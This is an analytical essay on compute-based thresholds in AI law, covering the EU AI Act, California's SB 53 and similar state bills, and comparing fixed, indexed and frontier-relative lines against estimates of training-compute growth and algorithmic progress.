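# Regulatory thresholds that move with AI progress: indexed, delegated and frontier-relative lines

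## What a regulatory threshold is for, and why a fixed one drifts

A regulatory threshold is a stated value or condition that triggers a legal duty or ban. Legislators use thresholds to exempt most people from a rule meant for a few. In the European Union, for example, an online platform must assess the systemic risks of its service once it reaches 45 million monthly users there. Regulators can check that number easily, and it roughly separates the platforms that could do large-scale damage from those that could not, although harm does not begin at exactly 45 million users.

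Laws and proposed treaties on advanced AI set thresholds of the same kind, increasingly in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. AI changes quickly, but the number in the threshold stays the same. A threshold that covered a handful of models when legislators wrote it may cover dozens a few years later, and it may also miss models that would have alarmed them.

### Training compute as a proxy for capability

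Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10^25 operations would take about a thousand of them a year. Real training runs need more chips because they typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of full speed.

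A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The usual rule is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out the corrections. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

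*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to risk through three correlations. First, models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, the error in their predictions, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Second, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, though capability improves less smoothly. Early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and then the skill jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Third, more capable models tend to pose greater risk, though much also depends on who uses them and what defences those users meet.

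None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as a first filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which precautions the developer must take. Capability tests track risk more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers can game them. Developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because at any given state of the art that gives them a weaker model. Training also costs more as compute rises, so most universities and small firms fall below a high threshold. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26.

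This defence has weakened somewhat since 2024. Heim and Koessler could then treat the later stages of training, in which developers refine a finished base model, as a small addition, usually around 1 percent of the compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, put the share for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 20 percent and admitted that they would probably not have foreseen the change. Some newer systems also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include that computation. Even so, compute remains the best early signal that either group could find.

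### The three layers of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines a general definition, a number, and a power to change the number.

A general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition gives no figure or date. Heim and Koessler infer that it refers to the most advanced models at any given time (the frontier), because legislators who meant those of a particular year would have named the year for legal certainty. That seems the better reading. Unreleased models probably do not count towards the frontier, since the definition of a general-purpose model, printed in an annotated edition of *Article 51*, excludes models that developers are using for research or prototyping before putting them on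 the market.

This kind of definition is hard to apply, so the legislators added a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold still matters most in practice, because it is the only part of the test that a developer can apply by calculation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers that ignore these duties (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

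The remaining layer, Article 51(3), directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law, subject to objection by Parliament or Council. This power exists to keep the fixed number in line with the definition, which moves automatically. So far the Commission has not used it to change the number. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has 10^25, although the legislators had amended other parts of the Act that year.

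### Two drifts

Two separate things pull a fixed compute number away from its purpose.

One cause of drift is the growth of training runs. Developers have been using several times more compute each year for their largest models, so a threshold near the top of the range soon falls to the middle. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model on the EU market that its developer had officially reported above 10^25 FLOP, and a few more, such as GPT-4, that outside estimates placed there. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and in mid-2024 no model had officially reached that. Had the order survived, its unchanged threshold would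 also have gone from above the frontier to below it.

Falling hardware prices add to this drift by increasing the number of firms that can afford to train a model on 10^25 FLOP, though they do not change what such a model can do.

The other drift comes from algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Better architectures, training procedures and use of data all contribute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. A capability that once required 10^25 FLOP therefore eventually appears in models trained with well below that amount, where no presumption applies. How quickly this happens is uncertain. Erben and colleagues point out that experiments at the scale of the largest models cost too much for outsiders to run, and that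 breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

The drifts have not cancelled out, because companies have tended to put the savings from better methods into still larger models instead of spending less. So the fixed line covers too many models at the top of the range, including older ones of little concern, and misses capable ones below it.

### What the line is supposed to track

Whether the number should go up or down depends on what the threshold is for, so updating it is more than a technical detail. The threshold could have at least three purposes: to single out the few most advanced models, to catch every model with some fixed level of capability, or to catch every model that poses some fixed level of risk.

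Suppose the largest training run in the world uses 100 units of compute, and a model needs at least 50 to break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Only three firms train above 50. Legislators set the threshold at 50, which serves all three aims, so they never have to say which one they hold. Some years later, the largest run uses 2,000 units, and better methods have cut the compute needed for the same break-in skill to 10. Legislators who voted for the same threshold would now need lines a hundredfold apart, at perhaps 1,000 to cover only the few most advanced models and at 10 to cover every model that can break into networks.

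The legislator who cares about risk may side with either of them. If defenders have used the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, the skill is less dangerous than it was, and the line can stay at 50 or go higher. If more criminals have taken up the tools and defenders have not made those repairs, the line should come down. Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a risk-based line may have to fall, since society may adapt in the meantime. That is right as long as other conditions hold steady or improve. But they also allow that malicious users may become more numerous or more capable, in which case the line might have to fall faster than methods improve. Another reason to expect the line to rise is that regulators chose the present numbers out of caution, before they knew which models were dangerous. If testing shows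 that the models just above the line are harmless, a regulator concerned with risk should raise it.

Erben and colleagues choose the first aim. They want compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU number to 10^26 FLOP. Their reasons include the regulator's limited capacity to assess models and a practical difficulty with the second aim. In the invented case, a line lowered to 10 units would catch the new, efficient models that can break into networks, but it would also catch every old model trained on 10 to 50 units, none of which ever could. A legislator could exempt models from before a certain date, but that would complicate the rule. The difficulty is a serious objection to using a compute number to hold capability constant, but not to the aim itself, which a test of what models can do might serve better.

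The AI Act does not settle which aim is right. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which calls for a rising threshold. The class of models it creates is named for systemic risk, which may call for movement either way. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for an update, which on its face suggests lowering the threshold. It also lists increased hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler suspect that including it was a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips change who can train a model but not how dangerous it is.

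Governments may also want to raise a threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported of France and Germany. That is a legitimate consideration, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the newly exempt models are, and a government that raises the threshold for this reason alone accepts some added risk in return. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised stating the desired outcome first and designing the threshold to fit it. It also recommended having a way to replace the metric as well as the value, which matters if compute keeps becoming a less reliable indicator of capability.

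### Five answers and two costs

Legislators and treaty negotiators have proposed or tried five ways of dealing with drift. They can fix the line and reserve any change to themselves. They can write a formula into the rule that changes the number without a new decision (an indexed threshold). They can let a regulator, a treaty body or another institution revise it (a delegated threshold). They can define the line by distance from the most advanced models of the day instead of by a fixed number, much as the AI Act's general definition does (a frontier-relative threshold). Or they can compare a model with what people of a stated skill can do (a human-baseline threshold).

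A moving threshold is harder to plan around. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months before a large training run begins, and that the run itself typically takes another two to six months, so the law may change after the firm has committed its money but before the model is finished. Moving the threshold also weakens consent. A parliament that voted for 10^25 FLOP, or a state that ratified a treaty containing that figure, has not thereby agreed to whatever figure a formula or committee later substitutes.

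## The case for a fixed line that only legislators or treaty parties may change

Both problems disappear if the number stays where the legislators put it. A developer can read the figure in the statute before ordering any chips, and the people who must obey it, or their representatives, voted for that figure. A legislature can still amend its statute, and the states in a treaty can agree on a new text, but nobody else can change the line. The view also rests on a guess that officials who can easily move a line will give in and move it once it starts to cost somebody money.

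Enacting a statute takes far more effort than issuing an agency rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the effort brings "a greater degree of democratic legitimacy and legal resiliency". It illustrates the legal risk of agency rules with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because judges at that time had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that practice, so an agency that set its own compute threshold without clear permission from Congress might now lose. Congress could avoid this risk by writing the number into the statute, because there would then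 be no agency interpretation to challenge.

### Pressure on a line that has begun to bind

Nobody has much reason to lobby against a threshold above every existing model, because it imposes no costs yet. That changes when the first firm is about to cross it. The firm can say what compliance will cost, while the people the rule protects are many, mostly unaware of it, and unable to name the accident it will prevent. If a regulator may raise the line by order, the firm has only one office to persuade. It will usually have a technical argument, because the number was only a rough proxy for danger and some models just above it may well be harmless. If only a legislature may raise the line, the firm has to win over a majority, whose members must vote for the exemption in public. AI companies have already loosened some of their own safety commitments under competitive pressure, so the worry is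 plausible.

American export controls on supercomputers offer some historical support for this argument. In the 1990s officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration repeatedly revised the figure to avoid hurting American manufacturers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* presents this as a case of updating too slowly, in which the measure itself eventually became obsolete and the controls did little good for several years. It could equally be a case of officials raising the limit whenever it constrained manufacturers, and probably both readings are partly right. Once foreign buyers can get a machine of a given speed anywhere, banning its export achieves little, and raising the limit gives up nothing. But the manufacturers would have wanted the limit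 raised in any case, and an outsider could not easily have told whether a revision was justified or merely a concession to them.

The case for a fixed line is stronger for stricter rules. If a reporting duty erodes, the public loses some information. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal to governments, sought a more serious kind of rule, an international agreement on limits that AI must not cross. If a committee can relax a prohibition on the basis of technical advice, the prohibition becomes closer to a licensing rule.

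Companies also have reason to prefer a fixed number, since a movable one could change to their disadvantage. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write that legislators fear an agency might stretch a law on extreme risks to cover mundane chatbots, or multiply the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, responds to that fear. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a Commerce Department official could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them. That protects firms from overreach, but it allows the thresholds to change only in the direction that would erode the law's coverage.

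### California's advisory review

The main working example of a fixed line is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning or other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer, whether or not the model is released. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each released model, while those that meet only the compute test must provide a high-level report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

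Only the Legislature can change these figures. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by rule, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts, but the final version removed that power. The Attorney General also sues companies that break the law, for up to $1 million per violation, so under the drafts one office would have decided both which companies the law covered and which to sue. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

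SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether and how to update the law's definitions. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend definitions under which "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies at that frontier. The line is therefore meant to single out the most advanced models rather than every model above some fixed level of danger. The section does not specify whether compute or capability determines the frontier, or whether unreleased models help to define it. Even so, if training runs keep growing, a department that follows this instruction will probably recommend a higher threshold.

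The section also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a compute number over a capability test. The department must also consider public input and similar thresholds elsewhere, and must align with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

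The first review is under way. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions by 1 June 2026 and announced information sessions for prospective commenters. It reserved the right to publish all responses under the submitters' names, which would let outsiders compare what companies asked for with what the department recommends. In early August 2026, California's register of agency reports, in the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and not yet filed.

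The review's weak point is that it guarantees only information. The section requires the department to make recommendations every year, but it does not require the Legislature to vote on them or to explain why it has not. Supporters of the fixed line can accept this, since inaction is also a decision by the people entitled to make it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, use the same two figures as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million, but are less specific about reviewing the definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must produce an annual report from 2028 that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final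 passage, gives the state's emergency management agency nearly the same task from 2029. Unlike California's law, neither text specifies what the definitions should track. A separate Illinois bill would have required a review of the definitions more like California's, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026.

New York's office can also make rules to implement the Act. It might use them to settle how developers should count operations, for example when they train one model on the outputs of another. It probably could not replace 10^26 with another figure, because American agencies can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it.

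New York also shows that a legislature can move its own line early. The first version of the RAISE Act combined 10^26 FLOP with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and it covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. On 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was to take effect, Governor Hochul signed amendments that dropped the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models. The amendments also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, which narrowed the group facing the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The changes were not simply a retreat, since they brought New York closer to California and may have spared companies some duplicated work. Still, the line moved before it had bound anyone, which weakens the claim that lines hold if only legislators can move them.

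### When the number outlives its purpose

The main objection to a fixed line is that it can drift from its purpose. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem, in which a rule relies on a proxy that stops tracking the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose it carelessly or because the technology changed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute thresholds are especially vulnerable because they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Either relationship can break down while the statute's wording remains clear.

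Arnold and Bernardo warn that if nobody updates a law, it could soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind.

The growth in the number of large models gives the objection considerable force by itself. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the first model to cross 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test weakens the objection somewhat, because 200 models need not come from 200 large developers, and a small firm whose model crosses the line in 2030 will face only the lighter duties. But revenue is also a proxy, for the means to comply, and does not measure danger. A young company with little revenue but a lot of investment could train the most capable model in the world and stay in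 the lighter tier.

These figures also weaken the argument from consent. A legislator who voted in 2025 for a line that caught a handful of models agreed to the number, but hardly to the two hundred models it may catch in 2030. If what matters is that the people bound by a rule, or their representatives, chose how far it reaches, then a fixed number gradually loses that advantage as its reach changes without a vote. The argument from predictability holds up better, because a developer can still tell from the 10^26 figure whether the rule applies to it, even when the figure no longer makes much sense.

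### Review dates, expiry and fast amendment

Defenders of the fixed line can reply that legislators should update it themselves, and that a well-drafted statute can require them to. The mildest such requirement is a scheduled review like California's. Arnold and Bernardo recommend predictable dates, set procedures and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that later changes stay within what the original legislators meant. Their advice is mainly about updates by agencies, but a legislature could also follow it when amending its own definition.

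A sunset clause goes further by making the threshold, or the whole law, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision, but it also helps a company that wants to escape the law, because the company only has to block renewal instead of getting a new law passed. Drafters who worry about erosion should therefore let the old number continue if legislators miss the date, though this removes much of the pressure to decide. SB 1047 had a similar provision, under which the original compute number would have stayed in force if the state agency had failed to choose one by 2027.

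The remaining device is to amend the statute quickly. The EU recently did so, although critics often say that legislatures are too slow for AI. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It came into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made substantive changes: it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers. California passed SB 53, a new law rather than an amendment, in 265 days, based on the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53*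 (2025).

Regulators can often change a threshold faster than legislatures, but legislatures at their quickest take a similar amount of time. An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule change, collect comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. In the EU, the Commission consults on and drafts a delegated act to change the compute threshold. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

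The omnibus is a favourable example, however, because it had a deadline. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, which put pressure on companies, governments and the Commission alike, and the amendments came into force six days before it. An ageing compute threshold becomes a little more outdated each month, but there is no particular month in which lawmakers must act. The best argument for writing review or expiry dates into the statute is that they would create a deadline.

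The omnibus did not change the compute threshold either. Its operative articles amend neither Article 51, which contains the 10^25 FLOP presumption, nor Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating other models. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The legislators did restate Article 97, which sets the terms of the Commission's delegated powers, and they kept the power to change the threshold in it. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either of them can revoke it at any time. So although the EU's legislators were already amending the Act, and many people already thought the number outdated, they left it to the Commission. They may have been content with the number, or too busy with the approaching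 deadline. In either case, a legislature that can act in eight months will not necessarily use that time to revise a threshold.

Fast amendment also weakens the argument from erosion. If a legislature can move a line within eight months of when it starts to bind, the line is not especially firm, and much of the omnibus gave companies more time. A defender can answer that the protection comes from requiring many people to agree, and to do so in public, rather than from slowness, and that the omnibus met both conditions. That seems right, but it is a more modest claim than the original argument, because it accepts that legislators will still move the line under pressure and holds only that they will have to answer for it.

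Treaties mostly lack the quick route. The omnibus needed two institutions to agree, while changing a number in a treaty may need the consent of every state that joined, often followed by a vote in each national parliament. A review date can put the question on the agenda, but a state that prefers the old number can withhold its consent by doing nothing. Treaty negotiators who want a line that is hard to relax can get one with little extra effort, provided they choose one they can still accept long after the models they had in mind are obsolete.

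## The case for automatic indexing

Legislators can also vote once on a formula for changing a threshold, which then updates without further action. A company that prefers the old figure can't preserve it by keeping the subject off the agenda, and would have to persuade the legislature to amend the law. Officials have no say over individual changes, so there is no point in lobbying them, and anyone with the formula and the published data can work out the current value. An index also keeps some of the consent that a fixed number offers, because the people who approved the formula approved whatever it produces, provided they understood how far it could move the threshold.

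### Thresholds in dollars

American merger law has worked this way for about two decades. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires companies to notify the government and wait before completing an acquisition above $200 million, or above $50 million if the companies are large enough. The law adjusts both figures every year by the change in gross national product (the total income of a country's residents) since the year ending 30 September 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calculates and publishes the new figures, which take effect 30 days later. For 2026, the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* puts the $50 million threshold at $133.9 million and the $200 million threshold at $535.5 million.

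The filing fees for the same notifications were not indexed. In 2019 the FTC pointed out that they had not been adjusted for inflation in over a decade, although the thresholds moved every year. Congress indexed the fees too in its 2023 appropriations act.

California nearly put an index into an AI law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would at first have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2026, the dollar figure would have been adjusted by the state's consumer price index, to the nearest $100. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the agency due to set the compute figure later could not have changed the dollar figure.

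A dollar threshold for training cost is already a rising compute threshold, because computation gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million would have bought roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If rental prices followed the trend, the same sum would buy about 3 × 10^26 three years later, before any adjustment for inflation.

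These precedents show that an index can run for years without controversy, but they involve small steps and well-measured quantities. The larger merger threshold rose about 6 percent from the FTC's 2025 figure of $505.8 million and has grown about 2.7-fold since the base year. A threshold that followed the largest training runs would grow 2.7-fold in about eight months.

### Two formulas for compute

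Let T0 be the threshold on the day the law takes effect and t the number of years since then. A legislator who wants the line to single out the most advanced models, measured by compute, needs it to rise as fast as the largest training runs do:

T(t) = T0 × g^t

Here g is the yearly growth in training compute. If the largest runs use 4.5 times as much compute each year, g is 4.5.

A legislator who wants the line to keep catching the same level of capability needs it to fall as methods improve:

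T(t) = T0 / e^t

Here e is yearly algorithmic progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year.

Suppose both legislators start at the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP. With g at 4.5, the rising line reaches 4.5 × 10^25 after one year, 2 × 10^26 after two and about 9 × 10^26 after three. With e at 3, the falling line drops to about 3 × 10^24, then 10^24, then 4 × 10^23. By the third year the rising line is about 2,500 times the falling one, even though both formulas have worked as intended. Arguably, one advantage of indexing is that it forces legislators to decide whether the line should rise or fall, which a fixed number lets them avoid.

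If e is 60, the highest of the prominent estimates, the falling line reaches about 5 × 10^19 FLOP after three years. A single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs that many operations in less than two days, so a law with that threshold would cover university coursework.

A legislator concerned with risk has no formula to use, because nobody publishes a yearly index of how well society defends itself against AI misuse.

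### How well researchers know the two rates

Estimates of g agree closely. Heim and Koessler put growth at about fourfold a year since 2010, Erben and colleagues at four- to fivefold between 2018 and 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) at about fivefold for the models that use the most compute. After three years, a threshold indexed to fivefold growth would be about twice as high as one indexed to fourfold growth, which seems tolerable given that 10^25 was itself a round number.

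Estimates of e are much further apart. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, is the usual starting point. It fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. It covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

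*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) used a broader measure of capability. Single benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) become too easy within a few years, so the paper combined many of them on one scale, which made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same test. Its main method gave a rate of about 6, ranging from 2 to 50 across model families. Two other methods in the paper gave 10 and 20.

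The highest figures came out the same month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, the analysis drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights the researcher chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a lower rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

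| Purpose of the line | Yearly rate | Source of the rate | 10^25 FLOP becomes, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest runs | 4 | Heim and Koessler | 6 × 10^26 |
| Follow the largest runs | 5 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1 × 10^27 |
| Hold capability constant | 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4 × 10^23 |
| Hold capability constant | 6 | Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10^22 |
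| Hold capability constant | 16 | MIRI, median | 2 × 10^21 |
| Hold capability constant | 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 5 × 10^19 |

The estimates disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. MIRI's data cover more recent years and include some of the later training stages, where developers have lately made large gains. The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from thin data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Ho that reviews all of these estimates, explains that developers often keep training compute secret, so a slope may rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or an implausible gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

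Some of the measured progress also depends on which compute researchers count. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. If researchers leave out the compute that went into the large model, this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. An EU index would need a value of e measured by the Act's counting rule, which none of these studies used.

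Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If better methods generally help more at larger scales, a threshold that falls at a constant rate moves into a range where the gains have been smaller, so the formula probably lowers it too fast. But the experiments used far less compute than modern training runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

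Ho's best guess is a rate of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50. He warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

### The error an index would carry

An error in the yearly rate compounds. If the statute assumes the wrong rate, the threshold after t years will be off by the ratio of the assumed and true rates, raised to the power t. The two ends of Ho's range differ by a factor of 25, so thresholds based on them would differ by a factor of 25 after one year and more than 15,000 after three. By comparison, the EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

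A fixed number is an index with a rate of 1, so it is not automatically better than an index with the wrong rate. Suppose the true value of e is 10 and the statute assumes 3. After three years, the indexed line is 37 times too high for its purpose, while a fixed line is 1,000 times too high. Measured by these ratios, an index that assumes 3 does better than a fixed line whenever the true rate is above about 1.7 (the square root of 3). An index that assumes 60 does better only if the true rate is above about 7.7. A legislator who wants the line to fall automatically should therefore choose a rate near the bottom of the plausible range.

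Even with a more accurate rate, the falling threshold would still catch old, weak models and more firms every year. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that a regulator that has to approve models could fall behind even under an unchanged threshold, and a falling one would add to its workload. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that a ban on dangerous training runs would need a falling threshold, but expects the approach to fail if a single consumer chip becomes enough to train a dangerous model.

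Present knowledge is therefore enough to raise a threshold automatically, but not to lower one automatically, except perhaps at a cautious rate and for a few years.

### Who publishes the index, and what happens if the trend breaks

A statute can fix the yearly rate in advance, or it can require someone to measure the rate every year, as merger law does with national income. With a fixed rate, developers can calculate the threshold for any future date, and nobody has to collect data. But the threshold keeps rising at that rate even if training runs start growing more slowly. Suppose the largest training run is ten times the threshold when the law takes effect, and the threshold then rises 4.5-fold a year while the largest runs only double. The threshold would pass the largest run in just under three years, and the law would then cover no new models.

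Such a slowdown is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although it did better on a range of benchmarks. One example doesn't establish that the trend has ended, but it shows that the most capable model need not have the largest training run. Erben and colleagues describe two ways in which a rising threshold could fail. Developers might keep improving an existing base model with later training that uses little compute, so that capability grows while total compute hardly increases. Or methods might improve faster than training runs grow, so that a threshold meant for advanced models would have to be lowered. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first problem and considered the second more pressing.

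A rate measured every year corrects itself after a delay, but it brings back some of the discretion that indexing is supposed to remove. Merging companies can do little to influence national income, and statisticians compile it for many other purposes. No comparable statistic exists for training compute. Few developers report how much they use, and much of the public data consists of Epoch AI's estimates. A company could also time its disclosures to push the index up. Whoever compiles the index must choose which models to include and how to average them. MIRI's figures of 16 and 60, for example, came from averaging the same slopes in different ways. If legal duties depended on these choices, lobbyists would try to influence them.

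The statute could limit this by naming the data source, the models to include and the method. A trend across many large models is harder to distort than the size of the single largest run, which is the measure used in the frontier-relative approach. The EU could base an index of g on its own records, because developers must already notify the Commission of models above the threshold. For e, a public body would first have to pay for experiments that train similar models with and without a new technique, an option Erben and colleagues raise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous record. That avoids estimating a yearly rate, but a single model like DistilBERT could lower the threshold thirtyfold.

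A cap on yearly changes to the threshold would limit the damage from a bad measurement. If the threshold could rise no more than threefold a year while training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, it would be about 3.4 times too low after three years. That would cover some extra models, but the error is small by the standards of this subject. The legislature could also suspend further rises once fewer than, say, five developers had trained a model above the line. Heim and Koessler think a regulator should be able to override even an automatic threshold, since a formula cannot account for new evidence about which models are dangerous. If the override lapsed after a year unless the legislature confirmed it, most changes would still be automatic.

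### Whether developers will cut compute anyway

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, rejects the whole approach. In April 2024 he argued, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that compute differs from the measures other laws use to single out large firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, and banks on the whole want to grow. But compute is a cost, which developers want to reduce with or without regulation, and a legal threshold gives them another reason. As evidence, Ball cited a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. (Parameters are only one factor in training compute, so the saving in training may have been smaller.)

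Ball objected to both rising and fixed compute thresholds. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest firms, which he thought already took safety seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it stays at 10^26, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would have used compute thresholds only for reporting, if at all, and otherwise relied on existing law, voluntary standards and better testing.

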